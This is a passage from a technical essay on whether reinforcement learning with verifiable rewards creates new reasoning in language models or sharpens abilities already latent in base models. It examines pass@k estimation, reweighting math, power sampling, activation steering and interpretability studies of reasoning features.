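The standard count is pass@k, the share of problems solved by at least one of $k$ sampled answers. Drawing exactly $k$ answers per problem gives a noisy estimate. Researchers instead draw a larger number $n$, count the correct ones, $c$, and average this quantity over the problems:

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The ratio is the share of all possible sets of $k$ answers, chosen from the $n$, that contain no correct answer. With 3 correct answers out of 1,024, the formula above gives an estimate of 26.6% for $k=100$. The formula is unbiased, meaning that its errors average to zero over repeated experiments. Putting the observed success rate, 3/1,024, into $1-(1-P)^k$ gives 25.4%, and estimates made this way are too low on average.

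Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this estimator in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* to compare base models with versions trained by RLVR. They set $n$ to the largest $k$ in each plot. When $k$ equals $n$, the formula only records whether any sample solved the problem, so the right-hand ends of their curves, which matter most for their conclusion, are not averaged over subsets of samples. On a test with 30 problems, one lucky answer to an otherwise unsolved problem raises the score there by 3.3 percentage points.

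### Lucky answers

Luck is a serious problem on the AIME, with its 1,000 possible answers. Someone who guesses blindly on each of 1,024 attempts gets a given problem right at least once with probability

$$1-(0.999)^{1024}\approx 64\%.$$

Blind guessing would find the answer to an AIME problem 23% of the time in 256 attempts and 12% of the time in 128. Yue and colleagues allowed up to 1,024 attempts in their AIME experiments. A 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems from 2024, and its RLVR version solved 19. Blind guessing would solve about 19 with that many attempts. Models often repeat a few wrong answers instead of guessing evenly, which could make lucky hits rarer or more common than this. But the raw score doesn't show how many of the successes came from reasoning.

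Yue and colleagues checked for this problem in several ways. They included programming tasks, where a program has to pass a set of tests and guessing almost never works. For mathematics, they checked solutions by hand. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school word problems, they looked at the problems that a model solved at least once but in fewer than 5% of its attempts. There were 25 such problems for each model. The base model had at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of its problems, and the RLVR model for 23. On the AIME, they first removed the problems that the base model occasionally got right when asked to answer without reasoning, which left 18. The base model solved seven of these in fewer than 5% of attempts. One was hard to judge, and five of the other six had a valid solution. This is decent evidence that rare successes can come from valid reasoning, but it rests on very few AIME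 problems.

The grading is also less clear-cut than the counts suggest. One AIME solution printed as correct concerns the 900 residents of a town, who own various combinations of four items. The base model abandons two attempts after reaching impossible equations, then starts again with a sound method. But it writes 1,924 for a sum that is 2,024 and subtracts 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the final answer, 73, is right. This counts as solving the problem if the capability in question is finding the method, but not if it is carrying the method out.

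Synthetic problems allow a stricter check. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, generated arithmetic word problems from known dependency graphs. A program converts each solution back into a graph and accepts it only if every step and the final answer match.

### How rewards amplify a rare success

The reweighting formula from the opening section shows how far reinforcement learning could raise a rare success. To derive it, write the reward minus the penalty for drift, for a single question, as

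$$\sum_y q(y)R(y)-\beta\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p_0(y)},$$

where $q$ is the trained model's distribution over responses and the second sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the drift. Training maximizes this quantity. The probabilities must add up to 1, which a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ enforces. Setting the derivative with respect to each $q(y)$ to zero gives

$$R(y)-\beta\left[\log\frac{q(y)}{p_0(y)}+1\right]-\lambda=0,$$

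and solving for $q$ gives

$$q(y)=p_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}\cdot e^{-1-\lambda/\beta}\;\propto\;p_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

The last factor is the same for every response, so it only makes the total equal 1. For two responses $a$ and $b$,

$$\frac{q(a)}{q(b)}=\frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(b)}\;e^{(R(a)-R(b))/\beta}.$$

Suppose a correct answer has probability 0.0001, a popular wrong answer has probability 0.5, and the correct answer has a reward 1 higher. The wrong answer starts out 5,000 times as likely. The correct one becomes more likely only if $e^{1/\beta}$ exceeds 5,000, so $\beta$ must be below $1/\ln 5000$, or about 0.12. At $\beta=0.2$ the wrong answer is still 34 times as likely as the correct one, but at $\beta=0.1$ the correct answer is 4.4 times as likely as the wrong one.

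Taken alone, the formula sets no useful lower limit, since a small enough $\beta$ can lift any positive probability. In practice the limit comes from sampling. In the common method GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and attempt $i$ receives the weight

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r+\epsilon},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation within the group, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If every attempt fails, every weight is zero, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. With eight attempts per group and a success rate of 0.0001, only about one group in 1,250 contains a success. So a solution can be in the effective support of a tester who draws 10,000 samples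 and out of reach of a training run that draws eight at a time.

### Higher at one attempt, lower at hundreds

In nearly every comparison Yue and colleagues made, the RLVR model did better with one attempt, but the base model caught up and usually passed it as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters was ahead by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The table shows results from training the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems from the competition collection Omni-MATH and testing it on other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500, a set of 500 somewhat easier competition problems.

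| GRPO steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

On Omni-MATH, the single-attempt score nearly tripled while pass@256 fell by 5 points. On MATH500, pass@256 had almost no room to rise, and the differences amount to a handful of problems.

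The RLVR model solved 19 AIME problems, all of which were among the 23 the base model solved. In a block of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and its starting model solved 19 of those. Programming problems best exclude guessing, but that starting model was instruction-tuned, so these results don't show what came from pretraining. Yue and colleagues also measured how well the base model predicted the RLVR model's solutions, which were about as predictable as the more predictable of the base model's own. This fits their view that the reasoning was already in the base model's distribution, but they tested only two problems, and the measure is an average per token, which doesn't give the probability that the base model produces that kind of solution.

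They concluded that RLVR makes models sample good solutions more efficiently without giving them new reasoning abilities. The claim about efficiency has strong support. The fall in pass@k at large $k$ doesn't follow from the reweighting formula. Applied exactly, the formula raises the total probability of a correct answer on every problem where it wasn't already 0 or 1, so pass@k would rise at every $k$. The fall must come from features of real training that the formula leaves out, such as the small number of attempts per problem and the fact that all problems share one set of weights. Raising the trained model's sampling temperature, which makes its output more varied, recovered only part of the loss.

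Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a stronger model's traces had a different effect. DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on solutions from its reasoning model R1, and the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, scored well above the base model at every $k$. Yue and colleagues took this to mean that the traces had introduced new reasoning patterns. The result does show that SFT can add problems to the effective support at these budgets, but we can't tell from one heavily trained model how many traces that takes.

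### When reinforcement learning does extend pass@k

Zhang, Neubig and Yue argue that the result depends on which problems one trains and tests on. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on synthetic problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then used reinforcement learning on problems from various ranges of difficulty. Whichever range they trained on, pass@1 rose on tests with 2 to 10 operations but pass@128 didn't, because the model could already solve nearly all of these problems within 128 attempts. This matches what Yue and colleagues found. When they trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model sometimes solved, pass@128 rose by up to 42%, and the gains extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, on which the base model had scored close to zero.

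Because of the step-by-step check, lucky answers can't explain these gains. The gains also show that reinforcement learning can bring a problem into the model's effective support even if it was outside the base model's. Some training problems do have to start inside it, and what the model learns on them can carry over to harder ones. In another experiment, pretraining had to supply enough examples of the elementary steps in a new setting, but not complete solutions of the required length. The models saw problems with a second kind of story, such as one about a school instead of a zoo, only in their simplest two-operation form. When these made up 0.1% of pretraining or less, reinforcement learning failed to transfer the longer reasoning to the new setting. At 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations.

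Cai and colleagues tried to raise pass@k in five larger models, at least three of which had already been fine-tuned. They sampled 256 answers to each training problem to find those the model could barely solve or just failed to solve. A stronger model wrote solutions to 20 of these, and they trained the smaller model on the solutions and then with GRPO. They did this three times. Averaged over two years of the AIME and MATH500, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the starting models, while plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Across all five models, 538 problems had gone unsolved in 256 attempts. After training, the models solved 226 of these but failed on 38 that they had solved before.

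This suggests that a few dozen traces from a stronger model can supply first successes for reinforcement learning to build on, as in Qu's experiments with component skills. Because the method includes those traces, it doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone extends the effective support. But some of the AIME scores are suspiciously low. One starting model, trained on a reasoning model's traces, scored 16.7% and 10.0% at 256 attempts on the two AIME years, while 256 blind guesses per problem would score 23%. Many of its responses probably never reached an answer the grader could read, so part of the gain may come from learning to finish its responses.

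### Sharpening without training

If reinforcement learning only concentrates probability on responses that the base model already favors, a different way of sampling should reproduce its gains without any training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this with power sampling, which draws whole responses in proportion to $p_0(y\mid x)^\alpha$. With $\alpha=4$, a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. Since

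$$p_0^\alpha=p_0\,e^{(\alpha-1)\log p_0},$$

this is the reweighting formula again, with the model's own log-probability as the reward and $\beta=1/(\alpha-1)$. It needs no checker and no right answers.

Power sampling raises the probability of a whole response to a power $\alpha$, while lowering the temperature does this to each next token without regard to what can follow it. Suppose one opening word begins only one possible response, which has probability 0.4, and another begins three, which have probability 0.2 each. With $\alpha=2$, lowering the temperature favors the second word, because $0.6^2$ is greater than $0.4^2$, while power sampling favors the first, because $0.4^2$ is greater than $3\times0.2^2$. Computing the exact distribution would require going through every possible response, so Karan and Du approximate it. They have the model generate part of a response, pick a random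 point in it, have the model regenerate everything after that point, and accept or reject the new version by a rule based on the probabilities of both. They estimate that this takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

On MATH500, power sampling raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.6% to 74.8% with a single final answer, compared with 78.5% for a version trained with GRPO. Power sampling scored higher than GRPO on MATH500 when given many attempts. On the programming test HumanEval, it scored 57.3%, compared with 53.7% for the GRPO version, which had trained only on mathematics. This result is stronger than a high pass@k in one respect, because power sampling finds good answers using the model's own probabilities, without anyone having to recognize them. But lowering the temperature alone raised the MATH500 score to 69.0%, about three-quarters of the gain from power sampling.

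Later studies found narrower benefits. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026), faithful sharpening helped only when the model was already reasonably well suited to the task, and simple best-of-N selection often matched or beat an approximate form of power sampling. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that the effect of a higher $\alpha$ depends on the gap between the scores the model gives to correct and incorrect responses, and that the best $\alpha$ differs from question to question. The dependence on this gap follows from the formula. If a wrong response is 5,000 times as likely as the right one, raising both probabilities to the fourth power makes it 625 trillion times as likely.

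### What the trained model decides differently

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested power sampling on harder problems. They trained three base models with GRPO and limited every response to 8,192 tokens. The table gives the accuracy of a single answer. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next token, and ordinary sampling uses a moderately low temperature of 0.6.

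| Test | Model | Greedy | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B-Base | 71.8% | 71.1% | 73.5% | 84.4% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B-Base | 74.6% | 76.0% | 78.5% | 89.3% |
| MATH-500 | Llama-3.2-3B | 46.8% | 46.2% | 49.7% | 59.3% |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-4B-Base | 16.7% | 10.0% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-8B-Base | 20.0% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
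| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Base | 13.3% | 9.6% | 13.8% | 22.9% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-8B-Base | 23.3% | 20.8% | 20.4% | 26.3% |

On MATH-500, power sampling recovered 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning. On the AIME, it gave no consistent gain over ordinary sampling and never clearly beat greedy decoding. It also damaged long responses. The share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. Power sampling favors probable text, which can include repetition because repetitive text is easy to predict. Zhang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the settings they tried, and a longer output limit might help.

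They then used the trained model to choose a few of the tokens. At every step, both models predict the next token from the same text. If their most likely tokens match, the base model samples the next token as usual. Otherwise, the trained model supplies it. On all 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, the base model Qwen3-4B-Base scored 10.0%, its GRPO version 19.3%, and this combination 18.4%. Taking about 4% of the tokens from the trained model recovered 90.5% of the gain, with a 95% confidence interval from 77% to 109%. On MATH-500, the same method recovered between 86.5% and 106.6% of the gain for the three models.

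The combined responses averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly twice the length of the base model's own, so at four percent the trained model chose roughly 250 tokens in each. On AIME, its first choice was always "Alright", which is how it usually starts. When Zhang and colleagues made the base model begin with that word and generate the rest itself, it scored 13.2%, which recovers 35% of the gain. The word contains no information about any problem, so this part of the gain is also latent in the prompt sense. The exact share is uncertain because the base model's score varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% from run to run, and the longer opening "Alright, I" reached only 11.6%.

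The later choices added another 5.2 points. Where the two models disagreed, using the base model's most likely token instead of the trained model's gave 14.7%, so most of the benefit came from the particular tokens and not just from less random sampling. In a set of successful responses, about three-quarters of the replacements that changed the text were ordinary changes of wording. Some marked a pause to check. The base model failed all 16 of its own attempts at a 2025 AIME problem, which was to count the pairs of integers from −100 to 100 that satisfy $12x^2-xy-6y^2=0$. The solutions form two families, of 51 and 67 pairs. In one combined response, after the total of 118, the base model would have started a new section, but the trained model's token was "Wait". The response then corrected for (0, 0), which belongs to both families, and gave the correct answer, 117.

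Adding words such as "Wait" by rule didn't work. The base model's score fell to 4.5% when it was forced to write "Wait" each time it began a new section after a formula. The base model's uncertainty predicts quite accurately where the trained model's probabilities will differ most from its own. But the base model lacks a way to choose the right token in those places, at least under the methods tested.

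These results count against one version of the sharpening account, in which the base model's own probabilities are a good enough guide to correct reasoning. On the AIME, they weren't. They don't count against the version in which training reweights responses by whether they are correct. In fact that version also predicts sparse changes. Adding up the reweighting formula over all the ways in which a partial response $s$ can continue gives the new probability of a next token $t$:

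$$q(t\mid s)=p_0(t\mid s)\,\frac{V(s,t)}{V(s)}.$$

Here $V(s)$ is the average of $e^{R/\beta}$ over the base model's continuations of $s$, and $V(s,t)$ is the same average after adding $t$. When the reward is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, and $\beta$ is small enough, the ratio $V(s,t)/V(s)$ is roughly the factor by which $t$ changes the base model's chance of ending with a correct answer. Most tokens barely affect that chance, so their probabilities stay about the same. If writing "Wait" after 118 doubles the chance of a correct answer, the probability of "Wait" roughly doubles. The trained model has learned from checked attempts which choices lead to success, but the solutions could all have been in the base model's effective support.

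The base model could probably already solve many of the AIME problems, given enough attempts. At 256 attempts it solved 61.6% of the 120 problems and the trained model solved 61.4%, well above the 23% that blind guessing would give. The token game from the 2024 AIME is one of 19 problems that the base model missed in all 16 attempts of the main run and the combination solved at least once, but 16 failures are weak evidence that the base model can't solve a problem. At 256 attempts the combination solved 67.5%. Its lead over the trained model is clear, but the confidence interval for its lead over the base model just includes zero. Zhang and colleagues don't take this as proof of reasoning that the base model couldn't have produced. The extra successes also aren't direct evidence about the base model's effective support, because another model chose about 250 of the tokens in each response.

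## The model contains parts the behavior can reuse

In the circuit sense, a capability is latent if the model contains parts that could carry out every step of a solution, even if nothing in the model connects them yet. Such a model may never produce a complete solution in thousands of attempts.

A circuit is a group of components inside a network that together carry out an identifiable computation. The components may be neurons, attention heads (units that move information from one position in the text to another) or directions in the space of activations. An activation is the list of numbers that the network holds at a given position and layer while it processes a text. In a transformer, each layer adds to this list:

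$$h_{\ell+1}=h_\ell+u_\ell.$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation that enters layer $\ell$, and $u_\ell$ is what the layer computes from it and from the activations at earlier positions. Because layers add to the list instead of replacing it, an early layer can store a fact along some direction and a much later layer can read it from there. Fine-tuning could therefore produce a new behavior by making a later layer respond to a direction the base model already had.

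### Readable, causal and reused

Researchers who say that a base model contains a part sometimes mean only that they can read some information from its activations. They usually show this with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts something from the activations, such as whether the running total in a calculation is even. A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. Activations preserve a great deal about the text, and the probe may be doing some of the calculation itself.

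A stronger claim is that the part causally affects the base model's output, so that changing the part changes the output in a predictable way. But even a part that does this may have nothing to do with what fine-tuning achieved. Establishing reuse requires evidence that the fine-tuned model relies on the same part for the new behavior. Fine-tuning might also reuse a part that had no effect on the base model's output, by connecting what the part computes to the output.

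Patching is one way to test for causal work. Suppose a model reads "The coin is in box A and the key is in box B. Box B contains the" and continues with "key". With the objects swapped, it continues with "coin". A researcher records one component's activation on the original text, copies it into the run on the swapped text and lets the rest of the network carry on from there. If the answer changes to "key", the component carried information about what is in box B. Let $m$ be the model's preference for "key" over "coin". The share of the effect that the component accounts for is then

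$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{swapped}}}{m_{\text{original}}-m_{\text{swapped}}}.$$

Ablation removes a part, and steering adds to it. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the two operations are

$$h'=h-(h\cdot v)\,v\qquad\text{and}\qquad h'=h+\alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering. If ablation destroys a behavior, the model needed that direction, though the direction may be one that the model needs for everything, so researchers also check unrelated tasks. If steering produces a behavior, the later layers can turn that direction into the behavior. This doesn't show that the model normally produces it in this way. To test for reuse, researchers find a part in the base model and then run the same tests on it in the fine-tuned one.

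### Entity tracking and backtracking

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) give an early example of reuse in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. They studied entity tracking, which is keeping track of facts such as which object is in which box, because models fine-tuned on mathematics do it much better than the models they came from. They found that primarily the same circuit tracked entities before and after fine-tuning, using the position of the correct object in the text. When run inside the fine-tuned models, the circuit found in the original model outperformed the whole original model. Prakash and colleagues attributed the improvement mainly to better handling of the positional information. This is good evidence of reuse, but it is weaker evidence about behaviors that a base model never shows, because the original model already tracked entities to some extent.

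Backtracking is closer to such a case. A model backtracks when it abandons a line of reasoning and tries another, often after writing "Wait". Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, compared the base model Llama-3.1-8B with a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning traces. They had the fine-tuned model solve 300 problems and used GPT-4o to mark where it backtracked. Then they ran the base model over the same texts and computed

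$$v=\bar h_{\text{before backtracking}}-\bar h_{\text{overall}},$$

the difference between its average activation shortly before a backtrack and its average activation overall. The most effective positions were 8 to 13 tokens before the backtrack, usually around the start of the preceding sentence.

Ward and colleagues computed a vector from the base model's activations. When they added it to the fine-tuned model's activations, the model wrote "wait" and "hmm" far more often. The vector worked about as well as one computed from the fine-tuned model's own activations, but neither vector made the base model backtrack. The vector from the base model didn't directly raise the score of the word "Wait", so its effect had to pass through later layers. They concluded that fine-tuning had repurposed a direction that already existed in the base model.

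The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and unrelated directions score near 0. Some similarity is expected because one model started from the other's weights and both processed the same texts, so the controls matter more. Vectors computed from other kinds of reasoning steps had much less effect, although random noise also produced some extra backtracking.

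The direction worked poorly as a probe for backtracking. It was active across most of the text, including many places where no backtracking followed, and the model sometimes backtracked without it. Ward and colleagues suspect that it is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking. They studied only one pair of models. The base model therefore had a direction that backtracking could use, but there is no evidence that it had a backtracking circuit. We don't know what the direction does in the base model, if anything.

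### Nine models and a borrowed sense of timing

A base model that already has the parts for reasoning might reason well once something triggers each part at the right time. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested this on nine pairs, each a base model and a "thinking model" trained from it to write long reasoning before answering. Four of the thinking models were trained with reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model, four with SFT on traces from DeepSeek's R1, and one, QwQ-32B, with SFT and then reinforcement learning.

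They first used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few directions at a time, to sort the sentences in each thinking model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. They then had the base model read the thinking model's solutions and looked for places where the two predicted different next tokens. They trained one vector for each category. Adding it to the base model's activations at those places made the base model more likely to predict the thinking model's token. They also trained a small network to set how strongly to add the vector.

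At test time, both models predict the next token. If they agree, the program outputs that token. If they disagree, the autoencoder assigns the thinking model's activation to a category, and the base model generates the token with that category's vector added. The thinking model determines when to steer and toward what kind of step, but the base model generates the text. The table gives the results on MATH500.

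| Base model | Training of the thinking model | Base | Base with steering | Thinking model | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
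| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | SFT on R1 traces | 66.5% | 68.1% | 93.4% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT on R1 traces | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | SFT on R1 traces | 63.4% | 69.5% | 97.0% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | SFT on R1 traces | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | SFT, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Over this test and two others, steering closed about 76% of the gap for the models trained by reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for the models trained by SFT, but their detailed results average 8.5% for those four models and 11% only if QwQ-32B is included. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, while SFT on another model's traces teaches it new ones.

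Control experiments on two of the pairs trained by reinforcement learning show that the vectors matter. The full method closed about 77% of the gap. Choosing a random category at each disagreement reduced this to between 20% and 28%, and replacing the trained vectors with random directions made the base model do worse than with no steering.

Still, the title claims more than the experiment shows. The base model gets a lot of help, because it is warned whenever it is about to depart from a better model's choice. Venhoff and colleagues argue that so few vectors, added to only 5% to 12% of the tokens, can't carry enough information to supply the answers. By a rough calculation, though, choosing 50 places in a 1,000-token response and one of 15 vectors for each can carry up to about 480 bits, while an integer below 1,000 takes only 10. The vectors probably didn't pass on the answers, since a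 handful of general-purpose vectors would be a clumsy way to do that, but the number of steered tokens doesn't rule it out. The vectors were also trained on the thinking model's tokens, and in that respect they resemble constant-shift adapters, a kind of very small weight change.

The low figures for SFT have more than one explanation too. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their method of finding vectors may work less well for these models. The models fine-tuned on R1's traces also write less like their base models and disagreed with them on more tokens. The fairest comparison is among the three pairs that share the base model Qwen2.5-32B, where the difference is still large, at 60% against 14% and 15%. But these models were heavily trained, so the comparison doesn't show what fine-tuning on a few hundred traces would do.

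Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who proposed the Master Key hypothesis, steered a base model without running a better model alongside it. They averaged the difference in activations between Qwen3-4B-Base and its post-trained version over a small set of questions, used a linear map to translate the result into the activation space of the larger Qwen3-14B-Base, and added it there at every layer. Accuracy on a set of mathematics questions from standardized exams rose from 61.1% to 71.3%, above the 67.8% of the larger model's own post-trained version. The added vectors are the same for every question, so they can't contain solutions. The ability to solve the additional problems was already in the 14-billion-parameter model, though the vectors may also help by getting the model to lay out its work or finish its answers.

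A more controlled experiment supports the idea that reinforcement learning can teach timing. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) used arithmetic with disguised numbers, which made ordinary mathematical habits useless. Some problems gave a starting number and asked for the result of a series of operations, so they suited working forward. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number, so they suited working backward. The researchers fine-tuned an instruction-tuned model with 1.5 billion parameters on solutions that worked forward, backward, or in a random mixture of the two, then applied reinforcement learning on longer problems.

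The model that could use only the forward method improved from 57.0% to 58.3%. The one that could use both methods improved from 47.0% to 95.7%, mostly because it learned within about 40 training steps which method suited which problem. But this model could already write complete solutions by either method, so its capability was also latent in the sampling sense, and reinforcement learning only had to teach it which method to choose.

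### Removing a part and putting it in

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, a study from September 2026, tracked individual features of a model through training. They too used a sparse autoencoder, but a much larger one, which approximates each activation as

$$h\approx b+\sum_{f=1}^{12{,}288} z_f\,d_f,$$

where $b$ is a constant, each $d_f$ is a fixed direction and only 32 of the strengths $z_f$ can be above zero at once. Separately trained autoencoders number their features arbitrarily, so feature 500 in one has no relation to feature 500 in another. Du and colleagues therefore trained a single autoencoder on activations from the starting model and all its later versions, which allowed them to compare the same direction at every stage.

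Their main model was instruction-tuned and had 1.5 billion parameters. A short run of reinforcement learning changed it little, mostly in the last layers. The features that grew stronger were active on things like arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks and the marks around formulas. When the researchers steered the starting model along these features, the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as the trained model's 17.5%. The share of correct answers regardless of format rose only from 27.5% to 33.3%, which is within the margin of error. So most of the gain from steering came from presenting answers in a form the grader accepted. A further 2,000 training steps raised the share of correct answers regardless of format from 30.0% to 40.8%.

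They also looked at 29 GSM8K problems that another model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, got wrong when it always chose its most likely token but got right after reinforcement learning. When they drew 64 samples per problem from the original model, it solved all 29 at least once. It was right in 23.5% of its attempts on average, so for many of these problems, training made the model reliable at something it already did fairly often.

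Du and colleagues then searched for features that do the arithmetic. They kept only those that met four conditions, including being strongly active in the starting model's rare correct solutions and more active after training. Removing this small set from the trained model cut its GSM8K accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2% and its MATH500 accuracy from 20.8% to 11.7%, but barely changed its performance on general-knowledge and logic questions. Removing a set of formatting features changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, and removing random sets of the same size had almost no effect. At this scale, then, the trained model needs these features for arithmetic. The same tests on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters were inconclusive.

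Holding the features at a chosen strength in the starting model raised accuracy by only 6 points, compared with about 34 from reinforcement learning. In the trained model the features stayed active throughout a solution, while in the starting model they gradually faded. Du and colleagues suggest that arithmetic depends on a computation the model has to keep going, and that holding the features at a fixed strength can't replace it. The features can be necessary for arithmetic, but adding them isn't enough if the rest of the model doesn't drive them.

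Prompting was more effective than adding features. In one comparison, a few worked examples raised the base model's GSM8K score from 39.6% to 74.8%, nearly the 76.0% it reached after reinforcement learning. On MATH500, the examples raised its score from 36.0% to 45.2%, about a third of the way to the 61.4% it reached after reinforcement learning. On GSM8K, the easier test, at least, the features were already part of a working procedure that a prompt could trigger.

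### Both operations, no composition

To test how much a model can do with the parts alone, Qu built a task whose parts are simple and known. Operation F moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and operation G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Starting from 70415, F gives 04157 and G then gives 34157. Applying G first gives 00415, and F then gives 04150. Each problem requires two to four operations, including both F and G, and a program checks every intermediate string and the final one.

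Qu fine-tuned three small models on F alone or on F and G separately, and gave some versions another 100 or 300 examples that mixed the two. Each version made 64 attempts at each of 150 new mixed problems, both before and after the same reinforcement learning procedure. The table gives the share of individual attempts that were correct at each stage. The figures for after reinforcement learning are averages over three runs.

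| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F only, then 100 mixed examples | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F only, then 300 mixed examples | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 mixed examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
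| F and G, then 300 mixed examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

The models trained on F and G separately performed each operation almost perfectly on its own. On the mixed problems, none of them succeeded in 9,600 attempts, which puts the average success rate below about 0.03%. Reinforcement learning then did not improve two of them, because it had no successes to reinforce.

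Gemma, however, improved to 47.6%. Qu later found in the training logs that before reinforcement learning, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of the six only once, its success rate was about 1 in 21,000 attempts. At that rate, 9,600 attempts on the new problems would produce no successes nearly two-thirds of the time, so the test couldn't distinguish Gemma from a model with no chance of solving them. Such rare successes were still apparently enough for training to build on. Qu found this explanation only after the experiment, but it fits the role of effective support in the sampling sense.

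These parts are skills that Qu measured from behavior, without looking inside the networks. A model that performs G reliably must contain some mechanism that computes it, but that mechanism may work only on a string taken straight from the question, not on one the model has just written. Training on single operations may also have taught the models to stop after one step. A base model that has read many complete calculations probably has not learned to do that.

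Testing skills separately can also miss a part that the model contains. The versions whose training included G only inside mixed examples scored 0% or 1% on G alone, but they occasionally solved mixed problems, and every problem they solved required G.

### When training teaches composition

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) report what looks like the opposite result in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They taught the instruction-tuned model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 25 operations on strings, such as removing vowels or repeating every letter, under meaningless names like "func_16". The model then had to apply several operations in a row. Reinforcement learning on problems with two operations raised accuracy on problems with three from about 5% to 30%, and on problems with four from 1% to 15%. The test problems used only operations that this reinforcement learning had left out, though the model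 had already learned each one individually. Reinforcement learning on single operations left accuracy near zero on problems with more than two operations, as did repeated fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions to two-operation problems.

On longer problems, training did more than make occasional successes more frequent. On problems with five operations, the trained model's lead over the starting model grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. Before training, more than half of the failures on problems with three operations came from ignoring that there was more than one operation. After training, that mistake disappeared, and the most common failure was carrying out a single operation wrongly.

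Yuan and colleagues describe this as learning a new skill by combining old ones, which seems fair for the longer problems. But their starting model already solved many of the two-operation problems when given enough attempts, so reinforcement learning had correct solutions to reward from the beginning. Two of Qu's three models lacked such solutions. The two results are consistent if a model has to combine skills by chance a few times before reinforcement learning can make it do so regularly, and if it can then combine them in longer chains.

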